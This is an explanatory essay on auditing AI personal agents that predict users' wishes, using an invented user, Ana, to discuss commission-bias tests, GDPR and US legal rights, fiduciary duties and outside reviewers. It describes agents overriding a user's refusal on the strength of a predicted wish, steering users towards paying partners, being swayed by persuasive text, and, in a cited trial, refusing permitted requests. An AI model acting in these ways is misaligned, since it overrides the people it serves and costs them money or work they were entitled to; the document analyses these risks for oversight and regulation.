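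The ten categories are also weaker evidence of intent than their name suggests. As an example of commercial manipulation in a publicly available model, Srivastav and colleagues give a small model that wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet" when a user asked which of two car brands to recommend. The answer disfavors Chevrolet but doesn't show that anyone intended it to. Ana's agent presents the reverse problem, because its wording can seem neutral even if a commission prompted it. A friend could ask "Have you thought about getting some help at home?" in the same words as an agent paid to ask it. To find out whether the commission matters, an auditor has to compare what the agent does when the commission changes.

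### Change only who pays

For this test, an auditor collects 100 household records like Ana's and runs a copy of the agent twice on each, starting from the same state. In one run, the cleaning company pays the vendor a commission, and in the other a savings bank does. Prices, ratings, wording and the order of options stay the same. After each run, the auditor notes whether the agent predicts that the household would rather pay to save time or keep the money.

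Suppose the prediction is the same in both runs for 83 households. For 14 others, the agent predicts a wish for cleaning when the cleaning company pays and a wish to save when the bank pays. For the remaining three, the predictions are reversed. If the payment made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would happen about 1.3% of the time. No household would notice, since each would see only one prediction, and it would sound reasonable.

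The test should record purchases separately from predictions. If the purchases change with the commission but the predictions don't, the commission is probably affecting the ranking of options. If the predictions change too, the commission is affecting the user model. The edit test can miss both effects because it changes an entry and leaves the commission in place.

A clean result doesn't fully clear the vendor. If the vendor has spent years training the agent on successful bookings from cleaning companies, the model may have learned to treat tiredness as a sign that someone will buy. Changing the payer during the test would not undo that training. An auditor also needs the vendor's cooperation to change the commissions. Ana can only check whether the entry about her Saturdays appeared soon after the vendor signed up its cleaning partner, which is a much weaker test. If it did, she would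 have reason to ask about the entry, but the timing alone would prove little.

### Which way the errors fall

Bias that comes from training should still show in the agent's mistakes. Honest errors about what people want should sometimes cost the vendor money and sometimes earn it money. Suppose 40 customers each dispute one entry, reviewers agree that all 40 entries are wrong, and 29 of the errors favour the vendor. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 in the vendor's favour would be

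Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰, for k from 29 to 40,

which is about 0.3%. The chance of a result this lopsided in either direction is about 0.6%.

The calculation assumes even odds that a random mistake favours the vendor. If the vendor earns commission on most of the things an agent could wrongly recommend, random mistakes will mostly favour it. If 70% of them would, the expected result is 28 of 40, and 29 or more would happen about 44% of the time. An auditor should estimate the share of random mistakes that would favour the vendor, either from a comparable agent whose vendor earns no commission or from the share of possible errors that would earn one.

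The 40 errors also need to be independent. If they all came from Ana's profile, they might trace back to only eight beliefs, such as "short of time". If six of those eight favoured the vendor, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance 14% of the time.

Disputes are also a biased sample. People notice a charge for a cleaner more easily than a discount they never heard about, which makes errors that favour spending look more common than they are. But people also object less to flattering claims, as Lee and colleagues showed using invented predictions, so they may leave a flattering reason for spending undisputed. The two effects may not cancel out, so a random sample of entries is safer than relying on complaints. The reviewers should decide which way each entry errs before they see who pays commission.

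### Innocent explanations and the case for personalisation

A lopsided result shows that the errors favour the vendor, but not why. The agent may give wealth too little weight, as Yun and colleagues' model did without any payment from a vendor. It may see all of the user's purchases but little of their saving, or the partner firms may be good at what they do.

| Explanation | What an auditor would expect to see |
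|---|---|
| The model underrates saving in everyone | Agents built on the same model lean the same way even if their vendors earn nothing from purchases |
| The agent sees spending but not saving | The errors shrink when Ana adds her savings account and her reasons for saving |
| The partner firms are better | People who compare the firms without seeing names or commissions choose the partners |
| Only partner firms accept bookings from the agent | Purchases go to partners, but predictions don't change with the payer |
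| The commission shaped the predictions | Predictions follow the payer, or the errors favour the vendor only where it earns money |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The harm to Ana may be the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Better data would fix an agent that can't see her savings, but would do little about a model that the vendor rewards for bookings. If a vendor finds an accidental bias in its own favour and doesn't correct it, it will have a harder time calling the bias innocent afterwards. Some legal scholars want a duty of loyalty that would make vendors answerable for such conflicts of interest.

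Vendors can reply that the alternative to personalisation is worse, and Lang gives a philosophical argument for this. An adviser with values built in by its developer suits only people who already share those values, and it will argue for them just as firmly after years of use. Generic advice is also of little use in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which the options are on a par and the person has to decide what to care about. Caring for a dying parent is one of Lang's examples, and Ana's choice between Saturdays and savings may be a small one. A personalised adviser can remind her of past commitments and change as she does. This is a reason to have a model of Ana, but such a model doesn't require anyone to pay the vendor when it reaches a particular conclusion.

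The commercial defence is that advertising makes AI tools cheaper or free, and that a company which gives bad advice will lose its customers. Wu and colleagues take both points seriously, but reply to the first that a free assistant which recommends worse products is worth less to its users than one without adverts. The second point does give vendors a reason to hold back, because people abandon services that annoy them with adverts. But customers can leave over bad advice only if they recognise it, and most people in Sabour and colleagues' trial found the manipulative agents helpful.

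A vendor that believes its predictions serve its customers could have one component predict Ana's wishes without access to commission data and store the predictions with a date. Another component would look up which companies pay commissions only after that. An auditor could use the dates to check the order, although this separation would not remove a preference that the model had already learned in training.

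## Legal rights over inferences and proposed duties of loyalty

So far, Ana's checks on her agent have depended on what its vendor was willing to show her. If she lives in the European Union, she has a legal right to some of that information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers profiling, which it defines to include using personal data to predict someone's preferences or economic situation. In the United States, her rights depend on her state. Proposals for a duty of loyalty go further than any of these rights.

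### What the GDPR entitles Ana to

- **Access (Article 15).** The vendor must give her a copy of the personal data it holds about her and tell her what it uses them for, who receives them and where it got any that she didn't supply. It normally has a month to answer.
- **Rectification (Article 16).** She can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own.
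- **Objection (Article 21).** If the vendor justifies its processing by its own legitimate interests, she can object on grounds specific to her situation. The vendor must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, it must stop whatever its reasons.
- **Automated decisions (Article 22).** She has a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. Where the vendor relies on contract or consent, she can still demand that a human step in, give her own view and contest the decision.

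Ana's options depend on the vendor's legal basis for processing her data. She can withdraw consent at any time, and she can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the general right to object doesn't cover processing that the vendor needs to perform its contract with her. Her strongest tool may therefore be the right to object to direct marketing. If the entry about her Saturdays helps sell a partner's cleaning service, she can argue that it is profiling for direct marketing. The vendor would answer that she signed up for service recommendations, but the commission would weaken that answer.

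### Whether a predicted wish is personal data

Ana can get a copy of the entry only if a conclusion about her counts as personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union has decided two relevant cases. In *YS and Others* (2014), three applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in the notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check data about themselves, not so that they can inspect how an authority applied the law.

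In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments that relate to a person by their content, purpose or effect. Ana's entry resembles the examiner's comments more than the Dutch legal analysis, because it is an assessment of her that the agent uses to decide how to spend her money. But a vendor might give her the entry and cite *YS* to withhold the reasoning behind it.

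The right of access also works best for data the vendor has stored. If the agent infers anew from old chats that Ana is short of time, and never records that conclusion, the vendor may have no record of it to copy for her.

### Rectifying a prediction that isn't yet true or false

The Court in *Nowak* also said that the accuracy of data depends on their purpose. An exam script exists to show what a candidate knew on the day, so Nowak couldn't use rectification to improve his answers. He could have used it if someone had mixed up his script with another candidate's, or if the comments on it didn't correctly record the examiner's evaluation.

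By the same reasoning, Ana could demand several corrections before anyone knows whether the prediction will come true. She could have the vendor remove a delivery order that a neighbour placed through her account. If "on reflection, Ana would rather pay" has become "Ana prefers to pay", she could have the original wording restored, because the shorter version misstates the agent's conclusion. She could also add "No, I'd rather finish the deposit by December" as a supplementary statement, so that anyone who consults the entry sees her objection.

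She probably couldn't have the prediction replaced with its opposite, since nobody has established that either. Her case is stronger if the entry contains a test. The entry of 4 May, for example, predicted that she would agree to a trial by 11 May. If she says no and the vendor still lists the prediction as live, the vendor is holding a plainly inaccurate statement. An entry with no date or test can't be shown to be wrong in this way, so the vaguest predictions are the hardest to correct.

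Article 18 may help her more in the meantime. If she disputes the accuracy of data, she can require the vendor to store them without otherwise using them while it checks, with a few exceptions. Her agent would then have to stop making bookings based on the entry. The article has no rule for a claim that checking can't settle, so a vendor could declare its check complete and start using the entry again.

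### When the prediction leads to a decision

Article 22 may apply to a vendor's user model even if the vendor argues that the model only makes predictions. The Court rejected a similar defence in *SCHUFA* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, since the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to explain it.

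*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The company might satisfy the duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

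Explaining how different data would have changed the result is close to reporting an edit test. Given the invented results for Ana's agent, an honest explanation would be that deleting the entry changed few of the agent's choices and that most of its leaning towards paid services came from elsewhere. Showing her the memory page wouldn't satisfy the duty.

It is less clear whether Article 22 covers Ana's case. A cleaning contract has legal effects, but the vendor could say that Ana made the decision herself, through a tool she had instructed. The company that assessed the credit applicants was not acting for them, whereas Ana's agent acts for her. If the agent asks her to approve each booking, the decision is no longer solely automated, and these protections may not apply even if the agent's phrasing of the question largely settled her answer. If she does obtain a human review, the vendor's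 reviewer will know no more than the agent about what she would want on reflection, but can usefully ask what evidence the agent had and whether she had already said no.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over the data they supply. They read the *YS* and *Nowak* rulings as leaving people little power to challenge how a company draws inferences about them. They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, which are those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but used in important decisions.

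Before using such an inference, a company would have to show why the source data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The proposal suits predicted wishes well because no one has to prove the inference false. Ana's vendor would have to justify inferring her wishes about cleaning from her grocery deliveries. It would struggle to show that the inference is reliable, because the accuracy figures for systems like its own don't cover reflective wishes. The right would also cover accurate inferences that people think a company shouldn't draw, which can't be challenged through rectification.

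The right has weaknesses for Ana's purposes. A decision about a monthly cleaning bill might not count as important, though a long series of such decisions could cost her more than a single refused loan would. A reasonable inference can also be wrong, and a vendor that had passed the test might treat its justification as permission to act. The right has not become part of the GDPR.

### The EU's digital omnibus

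The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, could change these rights. Its GDPR amendments were still a proposal in late November 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own. For now, Ana's GDPR rights are unchanged.

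The Commission wanted to let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council draft dropped the change. Summaries of the Council's October position by the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), and by the Society for Computers & Law, in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mention no change to Article 22 of the GDPR. This is consistent with the deletion having survived but doesn't prove it.

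The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would narrow the law's reach, as the National Law Review reported in *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). The Council would keep the existing definition and add an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Ana's vendor knows who she is, so its entries about her should remain personal data under either version. A partner that receives "customer 8841 pays to avoid housework" might not be able to identify her, and she might then have no rights against it.

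Lewis Silkin reports that companies could treat an access request as excessive if they can show abusive intent, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. An ordinary quarterly request from Ana shouldn't count as abusive.

The largest change may concern the legal basis for AI. The Council's wording would presume that companies developing or using AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data, according to *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* in The Paypers. The article draws on the privacy group noyb, which opposes the change and argues that it could make personalised advertising through AI lawful without consent. The text refers to the right to object, but critics point out that this right would apply anyway. If Ana's vendor switched from consent to legitimate interests, she could no longer stop the processing by withholding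 consent. She would have to find out about it, object and rebut any compelling reasons the vendor offered.

### California and Colorado

California's consumer privacy law defines personal information to include inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the company generated them itself. The company may protect its algorithm as a trade secret, but it can't withhold inferences merely because the algorithm produced them. If Ana lived in California, she would have a clearer claim to see "would rather pay to save time" than in Europe, where she would have to argue by analogy with an exam script.

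Her right to change the entry is weaker. She can ask the company to correct inaccurate information, but here too nobody can yet check whether the prediction is accurate. The state's regulations let a company delete disputed information instead of correcting it if the deletion won't harm her, and that could erase the record of her objection. The right to deletion covers information the company collected from her, so it may not cover a conclusion the company drew itself.

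California also has rules on automated decisions, and companies already using such systems must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules require notice, access to an explanation and, in many cases, a right to opt out. They apply when a system replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, work or health care. They exclude advertising, and the listed decisions do not include hiring a cleaner.

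Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law in the United States in 2024, but repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that the replacement limits companies' obligations to transparency and narrows consumers' rights over automated decisions. They add that state laws of this type generally apply only to listed areas such as jobs, housing and insurance, so they do not cover the kind of harm an agent can do by quietly favoring a service that pays commission.

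### The AI AGENT Act

At the federal level, Senator Mark Warner has proposed duties for agents like Ana's. He released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*. It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it, so it gives Ana no rights yet.

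The bill would require large online platforms to give access to agents that their users have authorised, and would require the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, forbids an agent to manage a user's purchases or accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes foreseeable harm or is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It also bars using the user's data for advertising, behavioural profiling or other secondary commercial purposes. No contract or consent can waive these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine describes those in the introduced bill in similar terms.

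The draft may leave three gaps for agents that act on predicted wishes. It refers to a benefit to the agent, but a commission goes to the agent's provider. A court would probably treat the provider's benefit as the agent's, since the provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, but clearer wording would settle the question. The agent must also keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. Ana could therefore see the booking, but the draft doesn't expressly require a record of the inference behind it. Finally, the draft defines these agents by their dealings with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers, so an agent that deals only with a local cleaning firm might not be covered.

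Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when the agent acts without permission. Ana could show that her agent breached its duty by booking the cleaner and still have to dispute the charge with the cleaning company.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

A simpler reform would be to make vendors disclose their commissions. FTC guidelines already call for disclosure of connections that could affect the credibility of an endorsement, though Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether regulators will enforce them against agents. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the agency's AI cases so far have concerned exaggerated marketing.

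They argue that disclosure would still fall short because it works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to assess it, and somewhere else to go. An agent's user may never see the options it passed over or how it chose, and the agent may act without asking for approval. Ana could read that "we may earn commission from partners" and still not know whether a commission shaped the entry about her Saturdays.

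They therefore want Congress to make the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents fiduciaries, legally bound to put their users' interests first, as lawyers must do for their clients. The duty would fall on the companies because software isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Existing agency law, which governs people who act for others, probably wouldn't impose this duty, because it requires the principal to directly control the agent. The duty would cover only the task the user had delegated and would start in sectors such as health and finance.

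The proposal would place four main obligations on companies. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything beyond the user's instructions, and consent before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough to enforce the duty, because users can't see most breaches and each one does them little harm. They also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC.

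Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that fiduciary law can be applied to AI agents unchanged. A human agent's reasoning is their own, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the companies that train the model, host it and build the application, as well as on its user. Most of those companies have no contract with the user. If Ana's agent favours cleaners, the vendor can blame the model's training, and the model's developer can blame the vendor's instructions. Placing the duty on both, as Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, makes it harder for either to escape liability, but someone still has to show which of them caused the harm. Cheong and colleagues want new rules for dividing liability along the supply chain, and technical records that make it possible to verify who was responsible.

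### Writing the duties into a contract

Companies could also promise loyalty without waiting for Congress. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the providers accepted defined duties of loyalty, care or obedience, or expressly denied being the user's agent. They left most of the risk with users through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability. Paying for a premium plan generally didn't change this.

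Greenwood, whose work the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, doesn't think providers act in bad faith when they avoid the full liabilities of agency law, since those liabilities could be commercially unworkable. He proposes that providers instead accept specific duties that outsiders can observe. For example, rather than promising only to be loyal, a provider would promise not to make any recommendation influenced by a seller's payment without disclosing it. A separate file records what the user has authorised, including spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions and how far the agent may act alone. A company building an agent on someone else's model could make these promises even if the model's developer didn't.

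He cites legal software as evidence that the market can support such terms. In the United States, a lawyer's communications with a client can lose their legal protection if an outsider sees them, unless the outsider is helping the lawyer as a confidential agent. Software companies serving law firms therefore routinely accept a limited agency role. But law firms can refuse to buy from a company that won't accept this role, and Ana has much less bargaining power. Her vendor would write both documents and could make the authorisation as broad as it liked.

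Specific duties can also conflict. A contract that requires an agent to carry out tasks and stay within its authority can make it too cautious. In Greenwood's trial, a model under such a contract sometimes refused requests it had permission to fulfil.

### Would "best interests" restrain the agent?

Warner's office said in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) that the bill would require agents to act "in the best interests of users". Genasci Smith and colleagues use almost the same words. Ana's vendor could accept this protective-sounding duty and still let its agent ignore what she says. If her interests are whatever she would want on reflection, the agent can claim to serve them by following its prediction of that wish instead.

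The rules that accompany a duty of loyalty determine how far it would stop this. The table applies several of them to one case, in which Ana has refused the cleaner, the agent still predicts that she will be glad of it, and the vendor earns a commission.

| Rule | Could the prediction justify the booking? |
|---|---|
| Act in the user's best interests, with no other rule | Yes. The vendor can present the prediction as evidence of her interests |
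| Don't steer her to partners in ways that materially undermine her interests | Perhaps, by the same argument |
| Disclose commissions | The rule doesn't decide this. She would know about the payment but might still get the cleaner |
| Take no personal profit from the role without her consent | No, but the rule wouldn't stop the agent booking a cleaner who pays nothing |
| Get consent before high-stakes actions | No, if a cleaning contract counts as high-stakes |
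| Follow her directions | No |

Traditional agency law imposes duties of both loyalty and obedience. Cheong and colleagues stress the difference between them. Loyalty governs the agent's incentives, while obedience keeps the agent within its authority and the principal's lawful instructions. A statute that imposed only the duty of loyalty would give Ana less protection than she would have with a human agent. The June draft avoids this by forbidding acts that conflict with the user's directions. Because violating any one of its prohibitions is a breach, the vendor couldn't excuse disobedience by showing that the cleaner benefited Ana.

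Agency law still leaves room for inferences about what someone wants. Riedl and Desai explain that an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands to be needed for its task. If someone asks an agent to send a document overnight without naming a courier, the agent may choose one. If Ana had asked for a cleaner, her agent could use its model of her to choose between Tuesday and Friday, but it couldn't use that model to make a choice she had already ruled out by saying no.

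The agent must also have that reasonable understanding when it acts, so even if she had got used to free Saturdays by August, that wouldn't give the agent authority to make the booking in May. The vendor might argue that she ratified the booking, since a principal can adopt an unauthorised act later by knowingly keeping its benefits. That argument would be weak if she hadn't known a material fact, such as the commission.

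The home insurance case, in which Ana cancelled the renewal by mistake, is harder. Under the June draft, carrying out the cancellation risks foreseeable harm, and ignoring it contradicts her direction. The draft doesn't rank the two prohibitions, but it requires the agent to act with ordinary care, which suggests showing her the bank record at once. If she couldn't be reached, a vendor could cite the harm rule to justify paying for the renewal. The vendor might then be tempted to use the same rule to describe exhaustion from housework as a harm that only a cleaner can prevent.

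A statute or contract could close that route by stating that a prediction of what the user would want is not a direction and doesn't widen the agent's authority. The agent could still use the prediction to make suggestions or to choose between options the user had left open. The drawback is that Ana's home would go uninsured if she missed every message and hadn't authorised the renewal in advance.

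## Review by auditors, chosen deputies and other AI systems

A duty of loyalty protects Ana only if somebody can tell when her vendor has broken it. She can read her entries and keep dated answers, but she can't see how the vendor trained the model or what its partners pay, and she will miss some errors in her profile. A professional auditor, a consumer organisation, a relative or an AI system from another company could check for her. Each needs different access, and any of them could be captured, meaning that they end up serving somebody other than Ana.

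| Reviewer | What it needs to see | What it can judge | Who pays | Routes to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional auditor | Training rewards, hidden instructions, commission contracts, a test copy of the agent, a sample of user models | Whether payments change predictions, whether the agent follows its entries, how often entries are wrong | Usually the vendor | It wants the vendor's business next year |
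| Consumer organisation | Ordinary accounts opened for invented customers | How rival products behave in the same situation | Members, donors or grants | It builds a product of its own, or needs the industry's grants |
| Friend or relative | The entry, its evidence and Ana's own words | Whether the evidence fits her life, whether the agent kept to her rules | Nobody | The agent chooses what they see, and they have hopes of their own for her |
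| Second AI | Entries, source messages, the offers the agent passed over | Unsupported entries, missing evidence, cheaper options | Ana, or the second company's partners | Its maker's commissions, or text that the first agent wrote to persuade it |

### Auditors and consumer organisations

The law firm ZwillGen's essay *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) argues that loyalty is harder than accuracy to audit from outcomes. An auditor can't tell from a spotless kitchen why the agent chose that cleaner, and so needs to see the incentives. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) recommends independent review of a developer's training and evaluation procedures against criteria based on users' interests, with documented reasons wherever the developer put engagement first. It treats a conflict of interest as a breach even if no harm follows, so an auditor working to that standard could report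 the commission without proving that it harmed Ana. The auditor could also change which companies pay commission in a test copy of the agent and count how many of its errors favor the companies that pay.

A vendor's own staff are poorly placed to do this review. ZwillGen imagines one human adviser nominally supervising 10,000 AI-managed clients. In an eight-hour day, the adviser would have just under three seconds for each. An outside auditor can review a sample, but one whom the vendor hires and can replace has an incentive to be lenient. Letting a regulator or a user group choose the auditor would weaken that incentive. In January 2026, ZwillGen described third-party audits before deployment as something regulators might come to require of AI systems in professional roles.

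A consumer organisation can audit an agent without the vendor's help because it can open accounts like any customer. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a 2025 workshop, proposes independent "agent audits" and simulations in a closed test environment, which Consumer Reports could lead or facilitate. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a joint project with Consumer Reports that plans an open, neutral rating service for agents.

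However, Consumer Reports is also a developer. Its post *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* says that it is investing in personal agents that act for consumers, and the workshop account describes its double role as advocate and product developer. If it rated Ana's agent while offering one of its own, the vendor could fairly object. Consumer Reports could answer by publishing its tests for anybody to rerun and by having another body rate its own product.

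### A second AI

An AI from another company could read every entry in Ana's profile overnight. It could check whether the cited messages support each one, look for evidence that the first agent left out, and search for a cheaper cleaner. But it has no better way than the first agent to find out what Ana would want on reflection, and if it shares the first agent's bias towards convenience, its agreement adds no evidence that the first agent is right.

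A second opinion is less useful when the two systems make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same ones, the second catches nothing new. This is more likely when both companies license the same underlying model. Ana can estimate the overlap by testing both systems on planted errors and counting how many both miss.

The reviewer also has to resist the first agent's account. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it could see how much ready cash the user needed. Ana's second AI should therefore read her original messages before the first agent's summary of them. The second AI's maker may earn commission from a cleaning company, or gain if Ana switches agents, so she should know what the maker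 earns from the AI's findings.

### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors have long relied on a surrogate, often the next of kin, to choose what the patient would have chosen. This is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the circumstances if able to, and the moral claim that this is the right decision. For an adult who can still decide, the guiding principle is to respect that person's autonomy and wishes. Ana can still decide, so even an accurate prediction of her choice would not give her agent a surrogate's authority.

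In *Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a father, as guardian of his unconscious daughter, to judge whether she would have wanted to stay on a ventilator. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before her parents could stop her tube feeding. Missouri's rule put the burden of proof on whoever claimed to know what the patient wanted. A similar rule for Ana's budget would leave her money where it is until the agent had strong evidence of her wishes.

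Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on a review of 16 studies of surrogates' accuracy. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time, and doctors did worse. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either.

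*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists individual studies with agreement rates from 33% to 100% and a median of 71%. In a 1994 study on that list, prior discussion was associated with higher accuracy, and in a 1997 study surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values. *I Wish I Knew* is more pessimistic, arguing that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". If so, they would make Ana's sister more confident without making her more accurate.

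High agreement can also mislead a reviewer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Asked about a clot-dissolving drug, they agreed in 96% of pairs. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so somebody who had never met them could have said "yes" every time and been right 97.5% of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance from how often each group says yes,

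κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

which is only a little better than chance. In the study's other three scenarios kappa was lower still. An auditor of Ana's vendor would need the same kind of correction that Yun and colleagues used for freedom of thought.

Some errors come from surrogates' own preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Ana's sister paid off her own mortgage at forty and may assume that Ana would want to do the same. Her bias would run against the vendor's, but the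 two may not cancel out.

### Predicting patients' choices by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a crude rule that ignored the individual patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4% on the scenarios where they could be compared, which were probably easier than average.

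According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use large surveys to link treatment choices to traits such as age, education and religion, then estimate what a particular patient would choose. Critics objected that a choice based on other people's answers doesn't respect the patient, even if it is correct. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* responded by proposing a version built from information specific to the patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends that proposal and reports that an early prototype by other researchers was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as relatives.

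*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* lists further objections. People can care about the reasons for a decision as well as its content, so a patient might get the treatment they would have picked and still object to how somebody chose it. Courts distrust "naked statistical evidence", meaning correlations that nothing connects to the individual. Two predictors may also contradict each other. All three apply to an agent that infers Ana's wishes about cleaning from what other grocery buyers do.

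Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against using personalised models to predict patients' treatment preferences. If a patient's messages and records reveal what they would want, the family can read them directly, with the dates and context that would be lost in training a model. If the records don't reveal it, the model will fill the gap from general patterns and still sound like the patient. She instead proposes a search tool that would find the person's relevant statements and show them word for word, with date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them.

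The dilemma only briefly covers intermediate cases, where a dozen weak clues point one way but none settles the matter. A model might combine such clues better than an exhausted relative. Part of the argument is also about models trained on a person's writing, whereas Ana's agent may look up dated notes when it needs them. The search tool would still suit Ana's sister well, provided she could search the records herself. She could read "I've lost another Saturday", dated 12 April, beside "I want to save", and ask Ana which one she would stand by.

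Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully validate a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. The patient can't confirm it and may die, or may recover with different preferences. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, on hypothetical cases, and on patients shortly before they lose capacity and after they regain it. Even then, preferences can change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. With Ana, a reviewer can avoid most of this difficulty by asking her now and again in a year.

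*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of such predictors. They thought that surrogates should decide how to use a prediction, and some worried that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care. A hospital that saves money and a vendor that earns commission would want opposite predictions, but both have a financial interest in the answer.

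### Access and privacy

Giving a reviewer more access can also expose more private information. Ana's sister needs to read the April messages to check whether Ana is short of time, but those messages may also mention a medical test or a quarrel with the sister herself. A professional auditor would need such messages from many customers, including some written by friends who never agreed to any audit.

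Good records make the problem worse. *Mi-Memory* (2026) presents a memory system designed to be inspectable, but leaves privacy enforcement to the platform that runs it. Among the open risks it lists is exposure through Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of files. An auditor wants every earlier wording of an entry, including those Ana may have deleted for good reason. One compromise would be to seal the old versions and open them only for a dispute, with Ana's consent.

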